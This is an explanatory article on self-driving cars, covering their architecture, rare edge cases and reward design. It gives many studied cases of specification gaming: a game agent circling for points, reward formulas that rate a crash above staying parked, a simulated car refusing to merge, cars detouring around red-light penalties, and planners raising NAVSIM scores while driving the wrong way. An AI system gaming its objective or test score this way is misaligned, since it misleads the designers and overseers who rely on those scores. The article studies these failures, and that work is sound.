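# Self-driving cars: specification gaming, rare events and whether the failures show that they cannot work

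## How a self-driving car is built and what can go wrong in it

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer steers, accelerates and brakes, using cameras and other sensors. People use the name for two different products. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system. It steers and brakes, but a human in the driver's seat has to watch the road and correct it. A robotaxi carries paying passengers without a human responsible for driving. By March 2026, robotaxis were running in a few US cities, including Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, reports more than 200 million driverless miles in the title of its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

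These cars also fail, sometimes in ways a human driver would find absurd. In 2025 a Waymo car killed KitKat, a well-known San Francisco cat, and other Waymo cars have driven past stopped school buses. Jones (2025) reported in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that deaths of pets helped prompt the company to publish a description of its software that December.

A car that runs over a cat or passes a stopped school bus has failed, but whether the failure shows that such cars cannot work depends on its cause and on what counts as working. The cause is rarely obvious from a video of the event. UN News (2026) reports that a United Nations regulation requires automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, which is a much lower standard than never hitting anything. The Congressional Research Service gives an estimate of 39,345 deaths in US traffic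 crashes in 2024.

### One braking decision

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles an hour down a city street at dusk, and a man carrying a large cardboard box steps out between two parked vans, 25 metres ahead. At that speed the car covers 13.4 metres a second. Hard braking, at 6 metres per second squared, stops it in about 15 metres. The car covers the other 10 metres in three-quarters of a second, so the computer has only that long to do everything it must do before the brakes take effect.

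A self-driving car's cameras record colour and texture, so they can tell a red light from a green one and read signs. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and returns a three-dimensional cloud of points. It needs no outside light, so the dusk that makes the man with the box harder for a camera to see doesn't affect it. Radar works similarly with radio waves, measures an object's speed directly, and works through rain, fog and dust. Waymo uses all three and argues that cameras alone are not enough. Tesla's robotaxi uses only cameras. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) explains that this choice rests on the company's claim that cameras and enough driving data can do as well for a fraction of the hardware cost.

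Other instruments (a satellite receiver, wheel encoders, motion sensors) locate the car, often on a detailed map of the street. The map shows where the lanes and crossings are, which leaves the software more computing time for anything new, such as a person who has just appeared.

Perception software then has to identify objects from the points and pixels. Detection draws a box around a cluster of readings and assigns it a label and a distance. The label for a man with a carton in front of his chest might be "pedestrian", or it might be "unknown object", since few pedestrians in the training images look like that. Tracking links this detection with those from the next few frames and uses the changes in position to calculate that he is moving at walking pace towards the lane. Prediction extends the track several seconds ahead. The man might keep walking, or he might notice the car and stop,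 and a good predictor assigns a probability to each.

The planner chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Many planners give each candidate trajectory (brake hard, brake gently, swerve) a score that combines the risk of collision with factors such as progress, comfort and traffic law, and output the one with the best score. Control software turns that trajectory into brake pressure.

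Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in roughly this order, with two additions. One is a slower model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, for scenes that need general knowledge. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the lanes may be physically clear, but the car should turn round. This model would not help with the man with the box, because Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control. The other is a separate validation layer, which checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and can block it.

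A mistake early in the chain carries through to the later stages. If detection misses the man, the planner will pick a smooth, legal, comfortable trajectory straight through him while working as designed. A check on the plan helps only if it uses better information about the street than the planner had.

### Separate stages or one trained network

In a modular system, engineers build and test these stages one by one. When something goes wrong, they can look at what each stage passed on, find the faulty stage and replace it. The weakness is in how the stages work together. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the research, point out that engineers may tune a detector to a measure of detection that has little to do with good planning. Such a measure might count a missed pedestrian in the lane and a missed parked car across the street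 as one error each. Information is also lost between stages. If a detector passes on only "pedestrian, 25 metres", the later stages don't receive the direction the pedestrian was looking.

An end-to-end system turns sensor data into a driving decision, and its developers train all its parts together, using errors in the final driving to adjust each one. In the narrowest version, a single network converts camera pixels into steering commands, but most researchers no longer use the term that narrowly. Many recent systems still represent objects, lanes and maps internally, and Guan and colleagues count them as end-to-end because training shapes those representations to serve the final plan. When such a system fails, it can be harder to find the part responsible. Waymo makes the same complaint about pure end-to-end designs, which it calls black boxes. Waymo has a commercial reason to criticize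 them, with Tesla as a rival, but the academic survey, which has no such commercial interest behind it, reports the same difficulty with debugging. Waymo's own design is a hybrid, trained end-to-end but with explicit objects and road elements that other software can inspect.

How the network learns matters as much as its architecture. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names imitation learning and reinforcement learning as the two most prominent end-to-end approaches.

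Imitation learning trains a system to copy recorded human driving. A simple version takes the human's recorded positions $x_t$ over the next few seconds and the positions $\hat{x}_t$ that the network proposes, and adjusts the network to shrink the error

$$L = \sum_t \lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t \rVert^2 .$$

Recordings of human driving are plentiful, and training a network to imitate them remains the dominant method. A well-known flaw is that small errors compound. If the car drifts 30 centimetres towards the kerb, the network has few examples of how to get back, because competent drivers seldom drift like that. Its next decision is therefore a bit worse, and the car drifts further. ChauffeurNet, a planner from 2019, addressed this by adding artificial disturbances to the training data, so that the network had examples of recovery to learn from. The method also treats one driver's path as the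 only right answer, when braking a little earlier might have been just as good or better.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to raise its reward, the number that a reward function assigns to each stretch of driving. Waymo does this in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common approach in which a system first learns ordinary driving by imitation, then uses reinforcement learning to improve in rare and dangerous situations. They hope the second step can make a car safer than a human driver, but they rely heavily on Tesla's optimism about its own product. They also list reward design among the unsolved problems. Guan and colleagues are more reserved. In the studies they review, reinforcement learning looks most useful as a supplement to imitation, for interacting with other traffic and recovering from the system's own errors.

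### Who is driving, and where

SAE International, an engineers' association, defines the standard levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which includes FSD (Supervised), the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises it, watches for hazards and steps in when needed. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis such as Waymo's, the system does all the driving, including bringing the car to safety when something breaks, and nobody in the car has to be ready to take over. No car on sale reaches Level 5, which would require it to drive anywhere a person can.

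The levels describe roles and are a poor guide to how well a car drives itself. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a driver who doesn't watch the road still has the role of driver. So when a Level 2 car hits something, investigators have to explain why both the software and the driver supervising it failed, whereas a robotaxi has no supervisor at the wheel.

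A self-driving car may have remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives it information or advice while it continues to drive itself. In an example from SAE International, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and the remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. The car requests help when it meets a situation it cannot handle, so it will not request help if its software has not detected a problem.

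Every Level 4 system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, hours and weather in which its makers intend it to drive. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. A narrow domain removes many hazards. A company that keeps its cars out of snow does not have to make them able to drive in it until it expands to a city like Minneapolis.

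### Rare events inside the domain

In any domain, however narrow, a car can meet an edge case, a rare situation that its design or training data did not cover well. Connected Automated Driving's *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021) quotes a definition by Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on automated-vehicle safety for many years, which requires that the situation be rare and still need specific design attention. The British standards body's *Edge case* (BSI, 2022) defines the term more narrowly, as a single rare but plausible value within a scenario, and reserves "corner case" for combinations of such values.

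The long tail is the very large set of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a paper on simulating driving from dashcam video, lists debris and animals, temporary lane closures, vehicles on the wrong side of the road, and snow and glare. Two of these often occur together. Rare situations are expensive to study because most additional driving records only ordinary traffic. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of difficult driving, researchers ran an automatic filter over 6,391,012 miles of logs and kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then cut this to 0.03% of the original miles. A large fleet still drives enough to meet rare situations regularly, and Waymo says its cars encounter "one in a million" events every week.

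Whether engineers can work through the tail of rare events depends on its shape. Koopman (2018) illustrates this with a car that meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, testing meets each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, the overall rate is the same, but testing meets only about 1% of the kinds. Fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide, rightly, because the arithmetic doesn't show which case real streets resemble.

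In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance "the unlikely hero" of the problem, provided companies get serious about how well it works. A person can interpret a scene that no engineer foresaw. But the car must first flag the scene as strange, and a rare event that resembles an ordinary one may never trigger a request for help.

### The boat that went in circles

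Some failures come from the goal a system is trained on rather than from rare events. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the program raced. Instead, the program steered the boat into a lagoon and turned in a wide circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way. Without finishing the course, the program scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

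This is specification gaming, or reward hacking, in which a system satisfies its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute the problem to the objective rather than the learning algorithm, which did what it was meant to do. They also warn that a better algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss, so a slightly wrong objective can become more dangerous as training methods improve.

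OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations as one remedy, because people playing the game would mostly try to finish the race. Training cars by imitation also makes this kind of failure less likely, but it leads to compounding errors. Developers who use reinforcement learning to deal with those errors have to write a reward function again.

The term "specification gaming" is easily stretched to cover every mistake a machine makes. Krakovna's earlier collection, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, limits it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". For a car, a fairly clean test is to score the event with the formula that trained the planner, using the true positions of everybody involved. If the bad manoeuvre scores well, the objective is at fault, and if it scores badly, the fault lies somewhere else. Outsiders can seldom run this test on a commercial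 fleet because companies tend to keep their formulas private, so a claim that a particular robotaxi "gamed its reward" needs more support than a bad manoeuvre.

### Four causes of failure

Driving failures can then be sorted by cause, each shown here with an invented example.

1. The objective rewarded the wrong thing. A reward function charges for every second of delay and nothing for passing close to cyclists, so the car learns to squeeze past them.
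2. The system did not perceive or recognise something. A grey mattress lies on grey concrete at dusk, and the detector reports an empty road.
3. No rule or training covered the situation. The car detects every member of a marching band correctly, has no examples of how to behave around a parade, and edges into the trombones.
4. The system carried out a rule on a false picture of the situation. A lorry has a stop sign painted on its tailgate, the software takes it for a real one, and the car stops dead on a motorway, just as the rule for stop signs demands.

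Missing the mattress gave the car a false picture of an empty road, and the painted sign also gave it a false picture, but the two failures need different fixes. The sign triggered a specific response that would have been correct for a real sign, so engineers could leave the stopping rule alone and add a check before it fires. The mattress triggered no response that engineers could examine, so they need a better detector or another sensor.

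A single crash can have several causes. Suppose a car drives into a fallen tree. The lidar returned points from the branches, but the detector had no category for a tree lying across a road and discarded them, which is a failure to recognise. It had no such category because the training data contained no fallen trees, which is a gap in coverage. If the developers had penalised needless braking so heavily that the detector learned to discard doubtful objects, the objective also contributed to the crash.

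## Reward functions that prefer a crash to a parked car

Robotaxi companies keep their training formulas private, but academic researchers publish theirs, at least in part, so anyone can work out what those formulas reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this for 19 publications on training cars by reinforcement learning, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. Only one of the ten publications they examined in detail described its training problem completely, so they had to get the missing details of the other nine from the researchers who wrote them.

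### Rewards for good habits

Most of what matters about a drive is known only at the end, when the car has either arrived or hit something. This makes learning hard, because if a simulated car drives for ten minutes, crashes and receives one bad score, the score doesn't show which of the car's 6,000 decisions, made ten times a second, caused the crash. Researchers therefore often use reward shaping, which adds small rewards along the way for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane.

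Knox and colleagues found clear shaping in 13 of the 19 publications and arguable shaping in two more. Some formulas gave points for overtaking or for keeping away from other cars. Others took points off for changing lanes, for turning the steering wheel and, in one case, for having the indicator on. These are reasonable rules of thumb, but they can be wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes still applies when the car changes lanes to get away from a driver who is weaving.

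Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping leaves the best policy (the learner's rule for choosing actions) unchanged if the designer attaches a score to each position and rewards only the change in that score. A car that gains five points by moving towards its destination loses them if it moves back, so it can't collect points by driving in circles, as OpenAI's boat did. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail, eight used shaping, but none of them offered this guarantee. Only one of the eight, on a racing video game, discussed the harm its shaping caused. Its cars took poor racing lines partly because the formula rewarded staying in the middle of the track.

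### A crash halfway or no trip at all

Knox and colleagues then compared two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Hardly anyone would choose the crash. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. Their estimates for five of the nine were:

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival |
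|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway driving with overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Turn at a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The top row comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. The paper's reward formula gives one point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for a collision that wrecks the car completely. A total wreck therefore cancels out a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. A car that crashes 500 metres into a one-kilometre trip gets 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane.

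Under all seven failing formulas, a safe arrival still scores at least about twice as much as the crash, because a crash ends the trip and forfeits the points for the rest of the route. A learner that can arrive safely will therefore score best by doing so. The error is in how the formulas weigh risk, which matters when driving safely also means driving slowly. The reward lost in a crash also shrinks as the car nears its destination, so under CARLA's formula a crash in the last few metres barely lowers the score. One of the seven formulas was for the racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not have to meet real-world safety standards.

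### The price of a crash in kilometres

Two formulas passed this comparison, so Knox and colleagues applied a finer test, which asks how often a car could crash before its formula scored parking higher than driving. Let $G$ be the total score of a drive, and let $p$ be the share of trips that succeed, with the rest ending in a crash halfway. Driving and parking score equally on average when

$$G(\text{idle}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

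At that value of $p$, the car completes $p/(1-p)$ trips for each one that ends in a crash, and the failed trip covers half the route. The distance per collision is therefore

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length}.$$

Suppose a 10 km trip earns 100 points, half a trip earns 50, parking earns nothing and a crash deducts $C$ points. If $C$ is 10, a car that crashes halfway still has 40 points, so crashing beats parking. If $C$ is 200, the same crash leaves it with −150. Driving and parking then score equally when $100p - 150(1-p) = 0$, where $p$ is the fraction of trips completed and every crash happens halfway. This gives $p = 0.6$, which is 1.5 completed trips per crash, or $(1.5 + 0.5) \times 10 = 20$ km per crash. A car that crashes less often than that scores better by driving than by parking.

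Each kilometre earns 10 points, so the break-even distance in this example is $C/10$ kilometres as long as $C$ is more than 50. To raise that distance to a million kilometres per crash, the designer has to set $C$ at 10 million, which is 100,000 times the reward for a whole trip. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites estimates that human drivers have one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Matching those rates would take penalties of 8 million and 248,000.

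The published formulas fell far short of this. The one for the junction turn breaks even at 0.11 km per collision, and the strictest of the nine, from a project on driving through crowds, breaks even at 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by multiplying the rate for American drivers of that age by 37. Even under the strictest formula, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers and still score better by driving than by staying parked.

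These distances depend on assumptions about trip lengths and speeds, some of which Knox and colleagues had to guess, but different guesses would not close a 2,000-fold gap. The calculation also gives later rewards full weight, whereas nearly all the projects discounted them during training. With a typical discount of 1% per tenth of a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 37% of its value. The distances therefore describe the formulas better than they describe what the cars learned.

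A penalty equal to the monetary cost of a crash could still be too low. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the formula in money, and they note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose the 10 km trip is worth $20 to everyone involved. One death then cancels out 580,000 trips, so driving breaks even with staying parked at one death per 5.8 million km, a far worse record than that of American drivers. But a passenger whose robotaxi stays parked will usually travel in another car. A designer who wants the robotaxi to be safer than that car has to set the penalty above the monetary cost.

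### Why a large penalty can teach a car to stay parked

Researchers set the penalty so low because a learner starts out driving badly, and a high penalty would teach it to stay parked. In the example above, if $C$ is 10 million and the learner crashes on half its trips, it averages about −5 million per trip, against zero for parking. Even a learner that crashes only once in 10,000 trips averages about −900. By the formula's standards, parking is the right choice for a learner that is not yet safe enough to drive, but a parked car gets no practice, so it never becomes safe enough.

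Knox and colleagues give two ways round this. One is to start with a policy that already drives fairly well, perhaps one from imitation learning. The other is to start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. In the example, driving beats parking as long as $C$ is less than ten times the number of kilometres the car currently manages per crash. A learner that crashes every 30 km therefore still does better by driving when the penalty is just under 300, and one that crashes every 3,000 km when it is just under 30,000. The low early penalties do no lasting harm, because the final penalty is the one the designer wanted. The plan is sensible, but Knox and colleagues did not test it, and they leave showing that a car can learn from a strict formula to future work.

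### The car that would not merge

Anyone can find a low crash penalty by reading the formula, but other flaws appear only once a learner is good enough to exploit them. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this by deliberately writing nine faulty rewards, four of them for simulated traffic, and training networks of different sizes on each.

In one traffic simulation, a car controlled by the network joined a motorway from a slip road while the other cars followed a standard model of human driving. The true goal was a short average commute with gentle acceleration. The network trained on a stand-in reward, or proxy, that replaced commute time with the average velocity of all the cars. The two measures sound almost the same, since faster traffic usually means shorter journeys.

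Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly, but larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Stopping can score better because the reward is average velocity. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, and letting one more car in slows all 21 cars to 23 metres per second. If the extra car stands still instead, the average is $20 \times 25 / 21$, or 23.8 metres per second, even though that car never reaches its destination.

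As the networks grew, the proxy score rose and the true score fell, with an abrupt drop at a certain size that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Tests on the smaller networks would have given little warning. Five of the nine faulty rewards led to worse results on the true goal, and four of those five showed a sudden transition. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a small network they trusted. On this merging task, their three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%, where guessing scores 50%.

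The merging task is an extreme case, however, because it was the only one they tested in which the proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated, so behaviour that raised one tended to lower the other. Some other proxies correlated positively with the true reward and still led to reward hacking, so a positive correlation does not guarantee safety.

Pan and colleagues deliberately put flaws in their reward functions. Knox and colleagues saw no "blatantly catastrophic loopholes" in the driving research published up to 2021, and they suspect that trial and error explains this. All eight research groups that described their process had adjusted the reward function until the car drove satisfactorily, and a group working that way would notice a car going in circles and fix the function. But a reward function tuned on one algorithm and short training runs may fail when someone trains a better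 learner for longer. These were also research systems, so a low crash penalty in one of them is not evidence that any robotaxi has one.

### Reward design in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has found loopholes that nobody put there on purpose. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, a popular planner for CARLA. Roach's reward includes points for driving at the correct speed, which is calculated by hand-written rules. At a red light the correct speed is zero, so a waiting car collects full points at every step. CARLA's traffic lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly, and in some training runs the planner learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. In many runs it eventually stopped doing this, but the finished planner still slowed down as it approached green lights.

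Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum of many small rewards with one main reward, the percentage of the route completed. At each time step $t$ the reward is

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod_i p_{t,i} - T,$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route covered in that step, and each $p_{t,i}$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for faults such as speeding. A collision ends the drive and also costs a fixed penalty $T$ of 1. The whole route is worth only 100 points, so a car can't earn anything by waiting.

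The simpler reward also worked better with larger training batches (the experience the learner uses for each update). When Jaeger and colleagues made the batches four times larger, the score of cars trained with Roach's reward fell from 34 to 2 on a CARLA driving benchmark, because on many routes the car learned not to drive. With the simple reward, the score rose from 21 to 38, and it reached 64 with far more training. Jaeger and colleagues designed the simple reward so that the policy that maximizes it also maximizes the benchmark score, so any flaw in the benchmark's scoring can carry over into the reward.

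This formula also scores a crash above a parked car, since a crash halfway scores $50 - 1 = 49$ and parking scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept $T$ small deliberately, so that the learner would not be penalized for starting to drive. Their planner still drives much better than the older one, so the comparison with a parked car is a poor guide to how well a car will drive after training. It is more useful for showing how a formula trades safety against progress when the two conflict.

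Other researchers use self-play, in which simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves. The best-known example is Gigaflow, which accumulated 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in ten days, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, report that Gigaflow's cars covered more than 3 million simulated km between incidents. They followed Gigaflow's general approach on a map of Tartu, in Estonia, where they hope to put their planner in a real car. Their collision penalty is low too. Even the highest setting deducts only 2 points for a crash at 10 metres per second, which equals the reward for reaching eight waypoints, or roughly 40 seconds of driving.

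Each simulated car had a randomly set penalty for crashing, so that cautious and reckless drivers would share the road. Pairs of cars that both had very low penalties made up about 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions, which shows that the size of the penalty affects behaviour.

Their planner also found a loophole at traffic lights. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalizes a car for touching it. Some cars swung into the oncoming lane, went round the end of the line and drove through the junction without the red-light penalty. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed 16% to this trick. Most of the rest came from a mismatch between the rules of their simulator and those of CARLA, where they tested the planner. The detour is a clear case of specification gaming because it avoids the red-light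 penalty used in training. They suggest an extra penalty for being in the junction while the light is red. Gigaflow's cars ran very few red lights with what seems to have been a similar reward, and Sisask and colleagues can't explain the difference.

A better reward formula does not solve every problem. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* compared a simple reward with one that added terms for comfort and lane-keeping. Cars trained on either reward rarely caused collisions when driving among copies of themselves, but neither coped well with traffic that drove differently. Several research groups therefore add human driving to the training. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a model of human behaviour as an extra source of reward. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), 30 minutes of recorded human driving cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 29% to 17% for cars trained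 on 100 maps. Three hours of recordings cut it only to 22%, while training on 10,000 maps with no human data cut it to about 3%.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, accept that the reward will be wrong and try to limit the damage. They start with a reference policy that already behaves acceptably, and assume only that the proxy reward has some correlation $r$ with the true reward in the situations that policy meets. They then train for the worst true reward that fits this assumption. In effect, the learner gets less credit for a high proxy score the more its behaviour differs from the reference policy's. A car parked on a slip road would lose credit if the reference policy rarely stopped there. The guarantee covers only situations that the reference policy visits, which seriously limits its use for rare events on the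 road.

Many researchers still use reward shaping. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists speed, heading and lane changes among the usual reward terms in CARLA. The reward in *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) combines progress, lane position, heading and speed with a penalty of 500 points for each collision. A car that stands still loses 7 points per step for being too slow, so in about 71 steps it loses as many points as it would in a collision.

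### The utility pole in Phoenix

A badly set penalty also contributed to a crash on a real street. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. The crash damaged the car but injured nobody. In June, Waymo filed a software recall, which is a formal notice to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that a safety defect exists and that a software update corrects it. The recall covered 672 cars, which ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates* describes as the entire fleet.

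Waymo's account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a crash to happen:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
- The perception system "assigned a low damage score" to the pole.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have steered around.

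The filing does not define the damage score, but the score presumably estimates how much harm a collision with an object would do, so a pole should score high and a paper bag low. If so, the software detected the pole and planned a path into it because it gave the pole too low a score. This is a misweighted penalty, like CARLA's 0.00002 points. Nothing in the filing suggests specification gaming, in which the car would have learned during training that hitting poles raised its reward.

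The reason for the low score is less clear. The Robot Report, a trade publication, says Waymo called it a software error, but the recall filing gives no cause. Engineers may have set the value for poles too low, or the perception system may have mistaken this pole for something softer, in which case the crash began with a recognition error.

The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the flaw may have been there for two years before this crash. It could have gone unnoticed partly because the car would have kept clear of a pole, whatever the damage score, if the map showed a hard edge in front of it or another object stood beside it. Waymo changed the software's response to poles and the map, and every car in the fleet had both updates by 6 June, 16 days after the crash.

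## Planners that raise a test score without driving better

Researchers compare planners by their scores on public benchmarks, and many now train planners to raise those same scores. A formula meant for grading then becomes a reward function, so bad driving that the formula doesn't measure can get worse while the score goes up.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In a closed-loop test, the planner's output moves the car, and the planner makes its next decision from wherever the car ends up. Tests in the CARLA simulator work this way. In an open-loop test, the planner receives a moment from a recorded human drive and proposes a path, and a program grades it. The recording doesn't change, so a planner whose path drifts towards the kerb never has to steer back. Open-loop tests are popular anyway, because they are cheap to run and use real camera images.

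The simplest open-loop grade is the average distance between the proposed path and the one the human drove. It failed badly on nuScenes, a dataset designed for tasks such as detecting objects. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), about 75% of nuScenes scenarios are trivial straight driving, so a planner can score well by continuing the car's current motion. AD-MLP, a small network that received only data about the car's own motion, achieved state-of-the-art results. Because it had no camera or lidar data, it would have driven into anyone who stepped in front of it on a real street.

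The NAVSIM benchmark was designed to fix this. It also uses recordings of real driving, but it excludes every scene in which a car that simply held its speed and direction would score above 80%. It also excludes scenes in which the recorded human scored below 80%, since many of those had faulty labels. This filtering lowered the average score for holding speed and direction from 79% to 22%. On the roughly 12,000 test scenes, a network that was given only the car's speed, acceleration and turning instruction scored 65.6 out of 100. The best planners with sensors in the original comparison scored 84.0 and the recorded humans 94.8, so a planner could no longer do well without sensor data about the road.

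NAVSIM grades a plan by simulating it. The planner receives the scene once and sets its path for the next four seconds. A simulated controller then steers a simple model of a car along that path, while other road users move as they did in the recording, even if the car is now in their way. The test is still open-loop, because the planner never responds to the results of its own driving.

### How NAVSIM scores a plan

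The score is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}.$$

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. Some collisions don't count, such as those that happen while the car is standing still.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 if it stays on it.
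- EP (ego progress) is the distance the car covers along its route, as a fraction of what a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed could cover safely. PDM-Closed has information that a car with ordinary sensors lacks.
- TTC (time to collision) is 1 unless the car gets into a position where holding its speed and heading would soon cause a crash, in which case it is 0.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within fixed limits, and 0 if they don't.

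Suppose a plan scores 1 on everything except progress, where it scores 0.8. Its PDMS is $(4 + 5 + 2)/12$, or 0.917. If the planner covers more ground and raises its progress score to 0.95, the PDMS rises to $11.75/12$, or 0.979, but if it hits a cyclist, the PDMS is zero.

This formula is better than most of those Knox and colleagues examined. A car that stands still when it could have moved gets no points for progress but still scores $7/12$, or 0.583, so it scores higher by staying parked than by hitting another road user.

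Human drivers lose points on NAVSIM almost entirely for covering less ground than PDM-Closed. The recorded drivers got practically full marks on every term except progress, where they averaged 0.875, and putting that into the formula gives 0.948, exactly their overall score. A planner can therefore beat the human score by making more progress, which may or may not be better driving.

The PDMS leaves out some traffic rules. NAVSIM measures whether a car drives in the right direction for its lane, but gives this measure no weight in the score. The original version of NAVSIM also doesn't check whether the car obeys red lights or stop signs.

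### Training on the score

*ReCogDrive* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner from Huazhong University and Xiaomi's electric-car arm that trains directly on this score. The planner first learns by imitation. It then proposes a group of paths for each scene, NAVSIM scores them, and training makes the paths with above-average scores more likely. An extra training term discourages the planner from moving too far from what it learned by imitation.

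Reinforcement learning raised the planner's PDMS from 86.8 to 89.6 in the paper's tests. The paper says that it produces "safer, more human-like driving trajectories", and the results partly support this. The planner stayed on the road in 97.8% of scenes, up from 95.1%, but its collision score hardly changed. The PDMS doesn't measure whether driving is human-like.

Other groups have raised the score further. Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CLOVER*, trained a network to predict the separate terms of the score and used it to choose among candidate paths. Their planner reached 94.5, 0.3 points below the recorded human drivers. They limited how far training could follow the predicted scores, because a planner that maximizes an imperfect prediction can exploit the prediction's errors.

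### Wrong-way driving at no cost

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, tested how much bad driving the PDMS fails to penalise. They took paths that followed the route correctly and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres at the same speed, so that some ran in oncoming lanes. They kept 42 pairs of original and shifted paths in which both avoided collisions, stayed on the road, made nearly equal progress and had identical scores for time to collision and comfort. The wrong-way paths travelled an average of 8.80 metres against the lane direction, but the average difference in PDMS was only 0.000019.

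The wrong-way paths would have scored 0.797 lower on average if the formula had multiplied the score by a direction term, as it does for collisions. However, Zhu and colleagues built these paths by hand, so the experiment shows that the formula has a loophole but does not show that any planner uses it.

To find out whether planners do this, researchers compared published planners before and after training on the score. Lane keeping is the share of scenes in which the car never stays more than half a metre from the centre of its route for about two seconds, not counting junctions. Heading jitter is the total wobble in the planned direction over four seconds, so lower is better.

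| Measure | ReCogDrive-2B before | ReCogDrive-2B after | NoRD before | NoRD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.738 | 0.846 |
| Driving direction | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Lane keeping | 0.860 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| Heading jitter (radians) | 0.50 | 1.69 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

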